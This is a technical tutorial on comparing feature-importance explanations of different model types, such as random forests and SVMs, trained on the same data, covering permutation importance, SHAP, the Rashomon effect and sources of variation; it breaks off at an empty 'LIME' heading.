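# Comparing the explanations of different models trained on the same data

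## What it means for two models to rely on the same features

In supervised machine learning, an algorithm fits a model to examples with known outcomes. Each example is a row in a table that contains the values of some features and an outcome, such as whether a patient survived. Features are input variables, such as the patient's age or how often a word occurs in a text. The model is a function that takes the features of a new row and returns a prediction. Analysts judge a model by its error on a test set, which consists of rows they left out of the fitting.

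Different algorithms can fit very different functions to the same dataset and still reach about the same test error, so the error alone does not show whether the models use the same features. This does not always matter, but it does when a biologist trains a model on gene data to pick genes for the next experiment. If an equally good model leads to a different list of genes, the choice of algorithm partly determines which experiments get done. Comparing the two lists requires a definition of "relies on a feature", and people use the phrase to mean at least three different things.

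### Two types of model

A decision tree predicts an outcome for each row of data through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features, such as whether age is above 60. A random forest is a large set of such trees. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) defines it as a collection of trees that each depend on an independent random draw and each cast one vote for a class. In Breiman's experiments, the algorithm grew each tree from its own sample of the training rows, drawn with replacement, and chose each split from a small random group of features. When the outcome is a number, the forest averages its trees' predictions instead of counting votes.

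A support vector machine (SVM) treats each row as a point in space, with one dimension per feature. The linear version separates two classes with a flat boundary, placed as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. The coordinates of these nearest points, called support vectors, determine the boundary. Real classes usually overlap, so the version used in practice allows some points on the wrong side but penalizes them. A linear SVM's score is a weighted sum of the features, so the weights can be read directly.

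Often no flat boundary separates the classes well. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes adding products and powers of the features as extra columns, so that a flat boundary in the expanded set of columns corresponds to a curved one in the original features. With terms up to the fourth degree, 30 columns become about 40,000. A kernel SVM gets the same effect without computing the extra columns. It scores a new row with a weighted sum of the similarities between that row and the support vectors, measured by a function called a kernel.

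A kernel SVM has no weight per feature to read. Random forests are also hard to interpret, and Breiman gave them an F for interpretability, while he gave single trees an A+. Kernel SVMs and forests are both black-box models, which means that how they turn inputs into outputs is too complex to read directly. Their internal parts can't be matched either, because a kernel SVM has no splits and a forest has no support vectors. A comparison has to start from inputs and outputs, which both types of model have.

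### Three claims that sound alike

Saying that a model relies on blood pressure could mean that its prediction for a patient changes when blood pressure changes and the other features stay fixed. It could also mean that the model's accuracy depends on blood pressure, so its predictions would get worse if someone shuffled the readings among patients. Or it could mean that blood pressure carries information about the outcome in the data, which is a fact about the patients and would be true even if no model had been trained.

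From here on, we use "rely" only in the sense that concerns output. A model relies on a feature if changing that feature, with the others held fixed, changes its output on relevant inputs. The three claims are often true together, which is probably why people mix them up, but it is easy to find cases where only some of them are true.

Suppose the outcome equals x, and a model predicts x + z, where z is pure noise. The model's output depends on z, but scrambling z doesn't change the average error, because the scrambled noise adds as much error as the original. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) points out that scrambling a feature can even make a model more accurate, if the model treats the outcome as rising with that feature when it actually falls.

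An explanation can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a linear model trained on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, and the researchers deliberately left out body mass index. They explained the model with Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides the credit for a prediction among the features. One version of the method, which breaks the links between features before measuring their effects, gave body mass index no credit. Another version, which estimates unknown features from the known ones, gave it credit because body mass index correlates with features that the model uses.

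Chen and colleagues call the first result true to the model and the other true to the data, and argue that each is useful in some settings. In a test on loan data, they changed applicants' features in the order each ranking gave, and the ranking that was true to the model lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. In a test on gene data, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the ranking that was true to the data recovered more of the 40. Comparing two models is closer to the loan case because it studies the models themselves. A method that gives credit to a feature a model never uses can hide a difference between the two.

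Another common procedure is to delete a feature, retrain and see how much accuracy drops. As Fisher and colleagues note, this compares two models. It therefore measures whether the training algorithm needs the feature when it has all the others, not how much either model relies on it. *Feature Importance* (2023) gives the extreme case, in which a feature correlates perfectly with another, so an analyst can drop it with no loss of accuracy and its score is zero. That score is correct even if the original model relied entirely on the feature.

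### Permutation importance

The usual way to measure how far a model's accuracy depends on a feature is permutation importance. One computes the model's error, shuffles the values of one feature among the rows, and computes the error again with everything else left alone. There is no retraining. The importance score is the rise in error:

importance of x1 to f = E[L(y, f(x1′, x2))] − E[L(y, f(x1, x2))]

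Here f is the model, y is the outcome, and x2 stands for all the features other than x1. L is a measure of error, such as the squared difference between outcome and prediction, and E is the average over the data. x1′ is a value of x1 taken from a different row, picked at random. Shuffling x1 this way keeps its distribution but breaks its connection with the rest of the row.

Fisher and colleagues define the score mainly as the ratio of the two errors and give the difference as an alternative. A ratio of 1 means that accuracy does not depend on the feature, and the ratio is undefined if the original error is zero. To avoid relying on the luck of a single shuffle, they average over every pair of different rows.

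Breiman introduced this idea in his paper on random forests, but his version depends on the forest's individual trees. Each tree is trained on a sample that leaves out about a third of the rows. He shuffled a feature in those left-out rows, ran them down the tree, and counted the extra mistakes in the combined vote. An SVM has no such trees, so it has no equivalent number to compare with the forest's. Fisher and colleagues instead shuffle the inputs to the whole model, which works for any model type.

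### Three models that predict the same thing

Models can make the same predictions while relying on different features. Suppose x1 and x2 are identical in the data, such as readings from two thermometers that always agree, and each has variance 1. Let the outcome y equal x1. The models f = x1, g = x2 and h = (x1 + x2)/2 all predict y exactly on every row of the data.

| Model | Output at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 | Rise in squared error, x1 shuffled | Rise, x2 shuffled | Rise, both shuffled together |
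|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| g = x2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| h = (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The value for f is 2 because shuffling x1 makes its prediction an independent draw from the same distribution as the outcome, and the expected squared gap between two such draws is the sum of their variances, 1 + 1. Shuffling x2 has no effect on f, which doesn't use it. For h, shuffling x1 changes only half of the prediction, so the gap is half as large and its expected square is a quarter of 2, or 0.5. A formula that Fisher and colleagues derive for linear models gives the same answers. With coefficients b1 and b2, the rise from shuffling x1 is 2[b1·Cov(y, x1) − b1·b2·Cov(x1, x2)], which for h is 2(0.5 − 0.25).

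So f and g rank the features in opposite orders, and h ranks them as equal. The scores of h also add up to 1, although its accuracy depends on the pair as much as the accuracy of f and g does. This equal dependence shows only when both columns are shuffled together, so that each row receives both values from the same other row. With two separate shuffles, h would score 1.5, because averaging two unrelated readings cancels part of the error.

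Features like x1 and x2 are substitute features, which carry much the same information, so a model can use one in place of the other. Breiman described this case for forests. If two variables are identical, a forest uses each about equally often, and shuffling either one raises the error by the same amount, which makes the forest resemble h. On a set of diabetes data, his forest ranked variable 2 first and variable 8 second. A forest with variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7%, and adding variable 8 reduced it only to 29.4%, because variable 8 mostly repeated the information in variable 2. The Lasso, a linear regression that keeps few features, instead tends to pick one feature from a correlated group, as Chen and colleagues note, so it more closely resembles f or g.

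An engineer would call the difference between f and g real, because if the second thermometer breaks, f keeps working and g fails. If the two readings can never differ, the difference between the models never shows, which is why the definition of reliance includes the words "on relevant inputs". Shuffling tests the models on rows where the readings disagree, and some analysts count this as a flaw because the data contain no such rows. Fisher and colleagues offer a conditional version that shuffles x1 only among rows with the same x2, so that no impossible row can arise. Because the two readings always agree in these data, the conditional shuffle changes nothing, and all three models score zero on both features.

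Shapley values that are true to the data can also fail to show which features a model uses. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) uses the function f(X1, X2) = X1 to show that a correlated feature X2 gets credit even though the function does not use it. When the two features are identical, each gets half the credit in f, g and h. Comparing f and g by these values would therefore show perfect agreement, even though the two models have no feature in common.

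### Same function, same explanation

Permutation importance is a function-based explanation because it needs nothing from the model except its outputs on chosen inputs. If two models give the same output on every possible input, their explanations of this kind must also be the same, even if one model is a forest and the other an SVM, as long as the analyst uses the same rows and shuffles for both.

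*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) requires that networks with equal outputs on all inputs get identical explanations, a property it calls implementation invariance. Several popular methods lack this property. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) constructed two decision trees that compute the same function with different arrangements of splits. The standard variant of TreeSHAP, a widely used algorithm for explaining trees, ranked the features differently for the two trees because it uses how the training rows divide at each split. Shapley values computed from the function alone were equal. If a method can give different explanations for the same function, a difference it finds between a forest and an SVM is weak evidence that the two models rely on different features.

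The guarantee requires the two models to be equal on every possible input, which test results never establish. Equal accuracy is weak evidence, because two classifiers that are each right on 90 of 100 test rows may make their mistakes on different rows and so disagree on 20. Label agreement, where two models give the same class to the same input, is closer to equality, but the scores behind the labels can still differ. With a cut-off at 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same label. Even identical scores on every test row are not enough, as f and g show. In practice, a forest and an SVM will hardly ever be the same function, because a forest's output changes in steps and an SVM's score varies smoothly under the usual kernels. Some difference between their explanations is therefore normal, and the important questions are how large it is and which features it concerns.

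### Breiman's Rashomon effect

In a 2001 essay, Breiman named the worry that equally good models give different pictures of the data. He called it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give very different accounts of one incident. He meant that a class of functions often contains many different equations with about the same minimum error.

Breiman's simplest example is a linear regression that may use only five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and generally many of the resulting equations come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman gives three possible equations. The first uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27; the second uses 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22; and the third uses 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only variable 8 appears in more than one, with a coefficient of −0.6 in the first and −13.2 in the third.

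Those equations are an illustration, but he had also seen the effect in his own work. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

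Breiman criticized statisticians who assume a form of equation, fit it, and read the coefficients as facts about nature. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, summarizes his argument that if many models fit equally well, nobody can tell which of them generated the data. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) say in *Position* that this Rashomon effect occurs in many real datasets. Fisher and colleagues formally defined the collection of good models, which is called the Rashomon set.

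The problem persists in larger models. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) looks back on a study with 39 colleagues of image classifiers, language models, medical imaging systems and clinical risk predictors. They trained several copies of each system, usually changing only the random starting weights. The copies had nearly the same test accuracy, but their results varied far more, sometimes ten times as much, on tests of specific behaviour such as sensitivity to pixelated images or to the gender of a pronoun. Copies of a single model type differed in these cases, so a difference between one forest and one SVM need not be due to the type of model.

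In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) extend the idea to models of different types, with random forests and linear and kernel SVMs among their 17 candidates. They count a Rashomon effect whenever two near-optimal models predict alike but rank the features differently. This criterion is very easy to meet, since swapping two features at the bottom of the ranking would be enough.

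Breiman's essay also compares different types of model, using the records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 features. In a logistic regression, a linear model for classes, features 7 and 11 ranked highest by their coefficients. In a random forest, 12 and 17 ranked highest by permutation importance. Breiman then applied permutation importance to the logistic regression too, and neither 12 nor 17 was in its top three. Features 12 and 17 were substitutes, because a forest with either one alone had an error of 14.3%, and using both did no better.

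The forest predicted better than the logistic regression, which complicates what looks like a clear case of two models relying on different features. The forest had an error of 12.3% and the logistic regression 17.4%, compared with 20.6% for predicting that every patient survives. Logistic regression on feature 12 alone had an error of 15.7%, lower than with all 19 features. Breiman concluded that the full regression was extracting little from the data, and its feature ranking may only reflect this weakness.

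## Training the models, and several of each type

Accidents of training can make two models' feature rankings differ. One model may fit poorly, as Breiman's logistic regression did, or it may have been trained on different rows or tuned for longer. Anyone comparing a forest with an SVM has to remove these causes first, then measure how much the forest's explanation changes with retraining, because a difference between a forest and an SVM means little if two forests differ just as much.

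### Equal conditions

The analyst should train both models on the same training rows, then use the same test rows to measure their errors and later compute their explanations. Otherwise, a difference between the explanations may reflect only a difference between the rows.

Preprocessing is harder to keep equal, because different model types need different preprocessing. A forest's splits depend only on the order of a feature's values, so rescaling a column hardly affects it. The usual SVM kernels depend on the size of the values, so income in dollars can outweigh a ratio between 0 and 1. Scaling every column for both models solves this. Categories are more awkward, because many programs turn one column, such as occupation, into a separate yes-or-no column for each occupation, which spreads one feature's importance over many columns. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues,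 2026) treats the preprocessing as part of the model. The explainer changes the original columns, and the model then encodes and scales them. Every model type therefore has the same list of features, and the explainer never creates a person with two occupations.

The numbers used for scaling should come from the training rows alone. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) selected the 1,000 most variable genes and scaled them on all patients before splitting the data. This step used no outcomes, but the test patients influenced the scaling, and Bensmail did not check whether that mattered.

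Both types also have settings that the training algorithm doesn't choose. For a forest, these include the depth of its trees. For an SVM, they include the penalty for points on the wrong side and, with the most common kernel, a width that controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. Tuning means trying several values and keeping those that do best on validation rows set aside from the training set. Tuning both types with equal effort would mean using the same validation rows, the same measure of success and about the same number of attempts. Hwang and colleagues judged all candidates by the same measure on a fifth of the training rows, but they tried six combinations of settings for the random forest and 24 for a simple neural network. Even equal counts would not be perfectly fair, because bad settings usually hurt SVMs more than forests. A sensible rule is to keep searching for each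 type until further attempts stop helping.

The analyst then needs a margin within which two accuracies count as equal, and should state it before looking at any explanation. Researchers have not settled on a value. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) allowed five points in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, and Bensmail allowed one. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) repeated their analysis with ten margins from 0.1 to 3 points. Testing several margins is probably best, because it shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice. On their image data, the choice of margin hardly affected the conclusion.

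The size of the test set matters too. One of Müller and colleagues' datasets had only 71 held-out rows, so a five-point difference in accuracy amounted to fewer than four rows. An accuracy of 86% on so few rows has a standard error of about four points, so a much narrower margin would mostly have selected lucky models. In Bensmail's study, by contrast, one group of models was only 0.21 points more accurate than another on average, but it was ahead in 96 of 100 splits, so the gap was real. Counting such models as equal means judging the gap too small to guide a choice between them.

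Plain accuracy is a bad basis for the margin when one class is rare. In a credit dataset that Hwang and colleagues use, 6.7% of borrowers fell seriously behind on payments, so a model that predicts trouble for nobody is right 93.3% of the time. Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, recommend two other measures for such data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each class, and for this useless model it is 50%. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four kinds of result:

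MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct positive and negative predictions, and FP and FN are the numbers of incorrect ones. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. For the useless model, the formula divides zero by zero, and the result is set to 0 by convention, the same as for random guessing.

### What to report besides accuracy

Label agreement, the share of test rows on which two models predict the same label, is an obvious addition. It is high for any two accurate models, because they can disagree only on rows that at least one of them gets wrong. Bensmail's models were right on 98.38% of patients on average, and two models with that accuracy must agree on at least about 96.8%. Bensmail measured 98.97% agreement between two groups of these models, which is only about two percentage points above that minimum, although it does imply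 that the models shared roughly two thirds of their mistakes.

The analyst should also measure how much the models' predicted probabilities differ, separately from whether their labels agree. With two classes, the average absolute difference between the probabilities is enough. Müller and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which also works for several classes. It compares each model's predicted probabilities with the average of the two models' probabilities, and ranges from 0 when the predictions are identical to 1 when the models put all their probability on different classes. A forest's votes convert easily to probabilities, but an SVM's raw scores are not probabilities, so the analyst has to fit a curve to convert them before comparing the models.

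For more than two models, Apicella and colleagues report ambiguity, the share of test rows on which at least two of the equally good models give different classes. For a pair, it is one minus the label agreement. Adding models can raise ambiguity but never lower it, because one differing prediction is enough to make a row count. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it reached about 50%. Any two of the networks may have disagreed on fewer photographs than that, so studies should also report the average disagreement per pair.

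### What is lost by keeping only the rows with equal labels

Müller and colleagues compared explanations only on rows where both networks predicted the same class, as did Apicella and colleagues. This restriction makes sense because many methods explain the score of the predicted class. If one model predicts "survived" and the other "died", the two explanations are for the scores of different classes. The restriction also isolates an interesting case, in which two models reach the same decision from different features.

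Comparing explanations only on rows where the models agree leaves out the rows where they certainly differ. If a forest and an SVM agree on 95% of patients, the choice of model matters for the other 5%, and the models may well weigh the features most differently for those patients. The omitted rows are not a random sample either. Labels flip most easily when scores are near the cut-off, and on several of Apicella and colleagues' datasets most of the disagreement came from a small group of inputs. Explanations may therefore agree more on the rows that are kept than they would on the full data. Pairs of models are also harder to compare with each other, because each pair is evaluated on a different set of rows.

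With two classes, the analyst can easily avoid this problem by explaining the same output for both models on every row, such as the score for "died", whichever class each model predicts. The analyst can then report the result for all rows, and separately for rows where the models predict the same class and rows where they predict different classes. Bensmail did something close to this, explaining every model on the same 200 held-out patients in each split. A separate random forest had given all of those patients a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, so the results describe borderline cases rather than typical ones.

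### Two models of one type can disagree as much as two types

Two models from the same pipeline can share few of their top genes. Bensmail rebuilt a published workflow that predicts resistance to radiation from 22,835 genes in 915 tumour samples, and refitted it on 20 random draws of the patients. On average, two refits shared about nine of their top 50 genes. Averaging the importance scores over all 20 refits gave a list of 50 genes, none of which was in the top 50 of every refit. If a forest and an SVM also shared only nine of their top 50 genes, that alone would not be strong evidence that the two types use the data differently.

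Each refit had its own test patients, so Bensmail checked whether the patients caused the difference. When one refit was explained on two separate groups of 40 patients, the two lists were nearly the same, with about 47 of 50 genes in common. Two refits explained on the same 40 patients shared only about ten genes. The difference therefore came from the models. However, the models did not perform equally well, with AUROC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) ranging from 0.745 to 0.883. Some of that spread is due to chance in small test sets, but it is far wider than any of the margins above.

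Within-type variation is how far explanations differ between models of one type after a new random seed, a new sample of the data or new settings. In an early example, Breiman's decision trees changed when he removed a little of the training data. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed measured this variation in neural networks in *Agree to Disagree* (2022). They retrained networks with identical architectures, changing only the random seed, the order of the training data or the dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. They then trained a simple classifier to predict which of two networks an explanation came from. If M is the share of correct predictions, their consistency score is 1 − 2·|M − 0.5|, averaged over pairs of networks. The score is 1 when the classifier does no better than chance and 0 when it is always right.

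| Model | Data | Accuracy | Consistency of SHAP explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | Handwritten digits | 98.1% | 0.07 |
| ResNet18 (deep image network) | Handwritten digits | 99.4% | 0 |
| Densenet-121 (deep image network) | Chest X-rays | 75.7% | 0.33 |
| Kernel SVM | Handwritten digits | 94.1% | 0.94 |

SHAP is a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values. The networks' scores are very low, but the measure is very strict. A faint, regular difference in a few pixels is enough for the classifier to tell two networks apart, so a score of 0 does not mean that they relied on different parts of the image. The SVM's score has a different explanation, discussed below.

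Müller and colleagues measured the differences more directly a year later. They trained 100 small neural networks on each of three tables (beans, breast tumours and radar signals) and 20 larger networks on news texts. Within each set, every network saw the same data in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed. They kept 99, 100 and 51 networks for the three tables after applying the five-point margin, and all 20 for the texts. The remaining networks' outputs were almost identical, with average Jensen–Shannon distances between 0.002 and 0.03.

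The explanations varied much more. Müller and colleagues used five explanation methods and compared each pair of networks by the overlap of their top features and by the distance between their importance scores. The overlap measures showed large and varied differences in nearly all cases. The distances were small for some methods on the tabular data, so how different the networks looked depended partly on the measure. They concluded that nobody should reuse one model's explanation for another, however similar their performance.

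Apicella and colleagues asked in September 2026 which source of randomness makes networks differ most. They trained sets of 100 networks, varying the starting weights, the order of the data or the dropout one at a time, and then all three together. On tables, varying the starting weights generally led to the lowest overlap between top features. It also led to the most disagreement between labels, even though fewer of these networks fell within the margin. The number of equally good models is therefore not a reliable sign of how much they differ. On images, the three sources had more similar effects. Apicella and colleagues can't say why, because they used different architectures for tables and images.

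### How the settings can decide the explanation

Models trained with the same seeds can still differ if their settings differ. Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regressions to tell tumours from normal tissue, using 100 splits of the patients and 100 values of a setting called C. A smaller C penalises large weights more heavily. Within each split, every model had the same training patients, so only C could explain the differences between models.

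The models with small and large C are the two groups that differed by 0.21 points in accuracy. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 for small C in 73 of the 100 splits and never for large C. CCK was among them in 2 splits for small C and 87 for large C. Overall, the two groups shared about 34 of their top 50 genes. The difference disappeared when Bensmail replaced the genes with uncorrelated combinations of them, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the models were using different genes that could substitute for each other.

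Many biologists deal with unstable explanations by training models over a grid of settings, averaging the explanations and reporting the top genes. Bensmail simulated this procedure and found that the average mostly reproduces one part of the grid. In a typical simulation, 41 of the 50 reported genes were also in the top 50 of a single fitted model. That model varied with the centre of the grid, with a rank correlation of 0.92 over 350 simulated researchers. Moving the centre from 0.01 to 10 changed average accuracy by only 0.06 points. But once the researchers set aside the genes that all the models share, their shortlists of ten follow-up candidates had only 2.4 genes in common.

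An SVM has a setting, C, that does much the same job. Bensmail did not test SVMs, but C probably affects their explanations too. A study comparing an SVM with a forest should therefore publish the grid and the chosen values for each type, and check whether neighbouring values with equal accuracy give the same ranking. Otherwise, an apparent difference between model types may come from where a grid was centred.

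### Noise from the explanation method

Some of the variation comes from the explainer rather than the models. SHAP fills in "missing" features with values from a sample of background rows, so a new sample can change the explanation of the same model. To separate the two causes, Hwang and colleagues trained five models with different seeds and explained them all with the same explainer seed, then explained one model five times with different explainer seeds. Their model types included single trees, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks.

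Retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than the explainer did on two small datasets, with 392 and 988 rows, but the explainer caused more of the change on two large ones, with about 45,000 rows each. This makes sense, because more training data makes the model vary less when it is retrained but doesn't make a sample of 100 background rows any less random. On the large credit dataset, two explanations of the same neural network for the same borrower had different top features in 43% of comparisons. The set of top three features differed in 49% of comparisons, which fell to 19% with 1,600 background rows.

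Hwang and colleagues could not control all the randomness in SHAP, so their split between the two causes is approximate. They also found that a stable explanation can be a poor one. Summarizing the background rows by a few typical cases made repeated runs agree much more closely, but on the credit data, the resulting top three features differed from those based on the full training set in 78% to 90% of cases.

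A comparison of model types should begin by explaining one model several times and raising the number of samples until the explanations stabilize. Müller and colleagues did this for each of their networks and found that some needed up to twelve times as many samples as others. The default settings of the software they used were too low for many of the networks.

### Why a new seed is not a fair test

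The cheapest way to get several models of each type is to change the random seed. This works for a forest, because the seed decides which rows each tree gets and which features it may use at each split. It does not work for a standard SVM. Training one means finding the weights w that minimize

½‖w‖² + C·Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·f(xᵢ))

Here f(xᵢ) is the score for row i, and yᵢ is its class, written as 1 or −1. The sum penalizes points that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The other term keeps the weights small. The whole expression is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the global one, and the squared term ensures that only one set of weights reaches the minimum. With the same rows and settings, any solver that runs to convergence finds the same weights, whatever the seed. Bensmail makes the same point about logistic regression with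 a penalty on squared weights.

The high consistency of Watson and colleagues' SVMs mostly follows from this property of the training problem. They saw it as a sign of robustness, but it doesn't show what would have happened with a different sample of images. The SVMs' accuracy also varied by several tenths of a point between runs. That should not happen if each run was complete and used the same images and settings, so something else probably changed as well.

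A new seed can still alter an SVM indirectly, because it can change the validation rows used for tuning or the curve that turns scores into probabilities. Some fast approximate versions also use random numbers in training. Changing the seed shows how much randomness an algorithm contains, which differs between types. On Bensmail's tumour data, new seeds left the explanations of boosted trees almost unchanged, with an average similarity of 0.98 on a scale where 1 means that the scores are in the same proportions. The figure was 0.86 for a deep neural network, and for logistic regression a new seed changes nothing. If an analyst compared a forest and an SVM by changing the seed, the SVM would look perfectly stable for a reason unrelated to the data.

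Resampling the training data affects both types, so it is the fairer common source of variation. The analyst draws, say, 20 random subsets of the training rows and trains one forest and one SVM on each. The test rows and the rows used for the explanations stay the same throughout. The 20 subsets give 190 pairs of forests, 190 pairs of SVMs, and 20 pairs of a forest and an SVM trained on the same rows. The analyst can tune again on each subset to include the variation from settings, or tune once to leave it out. Either is reasonable if the analyst reports which was done. Drawing the subsets without replacement is better, because drawing with replacement creates copies of rows. Copies of the same row can end up in both the training and the validation part, which makes the tuning too optimistic.

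Subsets are smaller than the full training set, so training on them probably exaggerates the variation somewhat. Forests also differ because their training is random, even when the data is the same. Using more trees reduces the effect of this randomness, and training a few forests on the same subset shows how much remains.

There is no standard number of models. Hwang and colleagues used five per source of variation, and Bensmail used 20 resamples. Apicella and colleagues tested how many networks they needed to estimate the share that falls within the margin. The typical standard error was about 10 percentage points with 10 networks, 5 with 50 and 3 with 100. They did not run this test for explanations, which may need a different number. The 190 pairs are not independent, because each model appears in 19 of them, so one unusual forest can shift the average.

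## Computing importance scores that can be compared across model types

After training the models, the analyst needs a list of importance scores for each. Most software computes one from the model's internal parts. These built-in scores can be useful for studying a single model, but they measure something different in each model type, so a forest and an SVM could rely on the same features and still have very different lists.

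### Built-in scores

A forest's built-in score for a feature, called its impurity score, is the total drop in impurity over all the splits that use the feature, with each split weighted by the share of training rows that reach it. Impurity is how mixed the classes are in a group of rows, usually measured by the Gini impurity. With two classes this is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of one class, so it is 0 for a group with only one class and 0.5 for an even mix. Software usually rescales the scores so that they add up to 1.

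The order of the splits affects this score. Suppose half of all patients have a fever, half have a cough, the two symptoms are independent, and patients have the disease exactly when they have both. A tree that splits on fever first reduces the impurity from 0.375 to 0.25, and its next split, on cough, reduces it from 0.25 to 0. Cough gets twice the score of fever, although the two symptoms play the same role in the rule. A tree that splits on cough first computes the same function but gets the opposite ranking, so the impurity score is not a function-based explanation. A feature's score can even fall when the model changes to give that feature a larger effect. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) calls the property that rules this out consistency, and points out that the tree scores then in use lacked it.

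Impurity scores are also biased towards features with many distinct values. Income can be split at hundreds of cut-offs, but a yes-or-no feature can be split at only one. The best of many useless cut-offs usually reduces impurity on the training rows more than a single useless one does, and the score counts this chance reduction as importance. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) note in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* that forests often overestimate the importance of continuous features for this kind of reason.

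Their own data show that the scores are a poor guide to whether a model has learned anything. In some of their artificial datasets, they flipped half of the labels at random, which left nothing to learn from either feature. One decision tree still scored one feature 1 and the other 0. In another dataset, the first feature alone determined the outcome, and the second was unrelated to the first feature or the outcome. A single tree gave all the importance to the first feature, but a forest with the same perfect accuracy gave 16% to the second. The 16% may not be pure bias, because a forest's random choice of features forces some of its trees to split on the useless one.

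A linear SVM's coefficients measure how much its score changes when a feature rises by one unit. They depend on the unit, so switching from dollars to thousands of dollars multiplies the coefficient for income by 1,000. Scaling the features fixes this within one model, but a change in an SVM's score is still a different quantity from a drop in impurity. A kernel SVM has no coefficient for each feature, so a comparison of built-in scores has to leave it out.

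Some neural networks for text represent each word as a list of numbers and average these lists, using attention weights to set how much each word contributes. By that point, a word's numbers may already contain information from its neighbours. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call attention a partial explanation at best, because a high weight does not show why a word matters for the prediction. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared attention with five other explanation methods on two kinds of network, and in most cases none of the methods agreed.

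### SHAP

Like permutation importance, the general forms of SHAP and LIME need only a model's outputs. But they score the features for one prediction at a time, such as one patient's risk, and they measure changes in the output rather than the error, which fits the definition of reliance more closely.

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It starts from a quantity v(S), the model's average output when only the features in a set S are known. With no features known, this is the average prediction, and with all of them known, it is the prediction for this patient. Adding the features one at a time moves the value from the first number to the second. How much each feature moves it can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders:

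φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i, M is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Two features have only two orders, so the formula becomes

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

The scores add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other method of splitting the prediction into a sum combines this property with consistency and a score of zero for missing features.

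For a linear model with weights wⱼ, the score has a simple form:

φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ])

Learning the patient's age replaces the average age with the actual one, which moves the output by the same amount whatever else is known, so every term in the SHAP average is equal. The formula gives age a score of zero for a patient of average age, however large the coefficient for age is. The units also cancel, so a SHAP score, unlike a coefficient, is the same whether the table gives income in dollars or thousands of dollars.

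Computing v(S) requires filling in the unknown features. The interventional version, which is true to the model, fills them in without using the known features, while the conditional version, which is true to the data, takes the known features into account. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP conditionally, but their general approximations assume that the features are independent, which in practice gives the interventional version. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) proves that both versions give the same v(S) if the features are independent.

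The interventional and conditional scores differ when features are correlated, as they did for body mass index. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) derives the simple formula for the conditional version only for independent features. Suppose a model's output is just x1, and x1 and x2 follow a joint normal distribution with means of 0, variances of 1 and correlation ρ. The interventional scores for x1 and x2 are x1 and 0, while the conditional scores are x1 − ρx2/2 and ρx2/2. If ρ is 0.9 and both features equal 1, the conditional version gives 0.55 to x1 and 0.45 to x2, even though the model doesn't use x2. Sarpong and Commey recommend the interventional version as the default for tree models on tabular data, and it also suits comparisons of how much models rely on each feature.

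Like shuffling, the interventional version can create impossible rows, such as one that combines one patient's height with another's weight. A forest and an SVM may behave very differently on these rows. A forest's output stays flat beyond its outermost splits, while the score of an SVM with the most common kernel approaches a constant far from the support vectors. Some of the difference between their SHAP scores may come from these impossible patients. This reflects a real difference between the functions, but it may not matter for anyone the models will assess.

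The number of sets S doubles with each extra feature, so exact computation soon becomes too slow for most models. Kernel SHAP evaluates only a sample of the sets and uses a weighted linear regression to estimate all the scores at once. It works for both forests and SVMs.

### LIME

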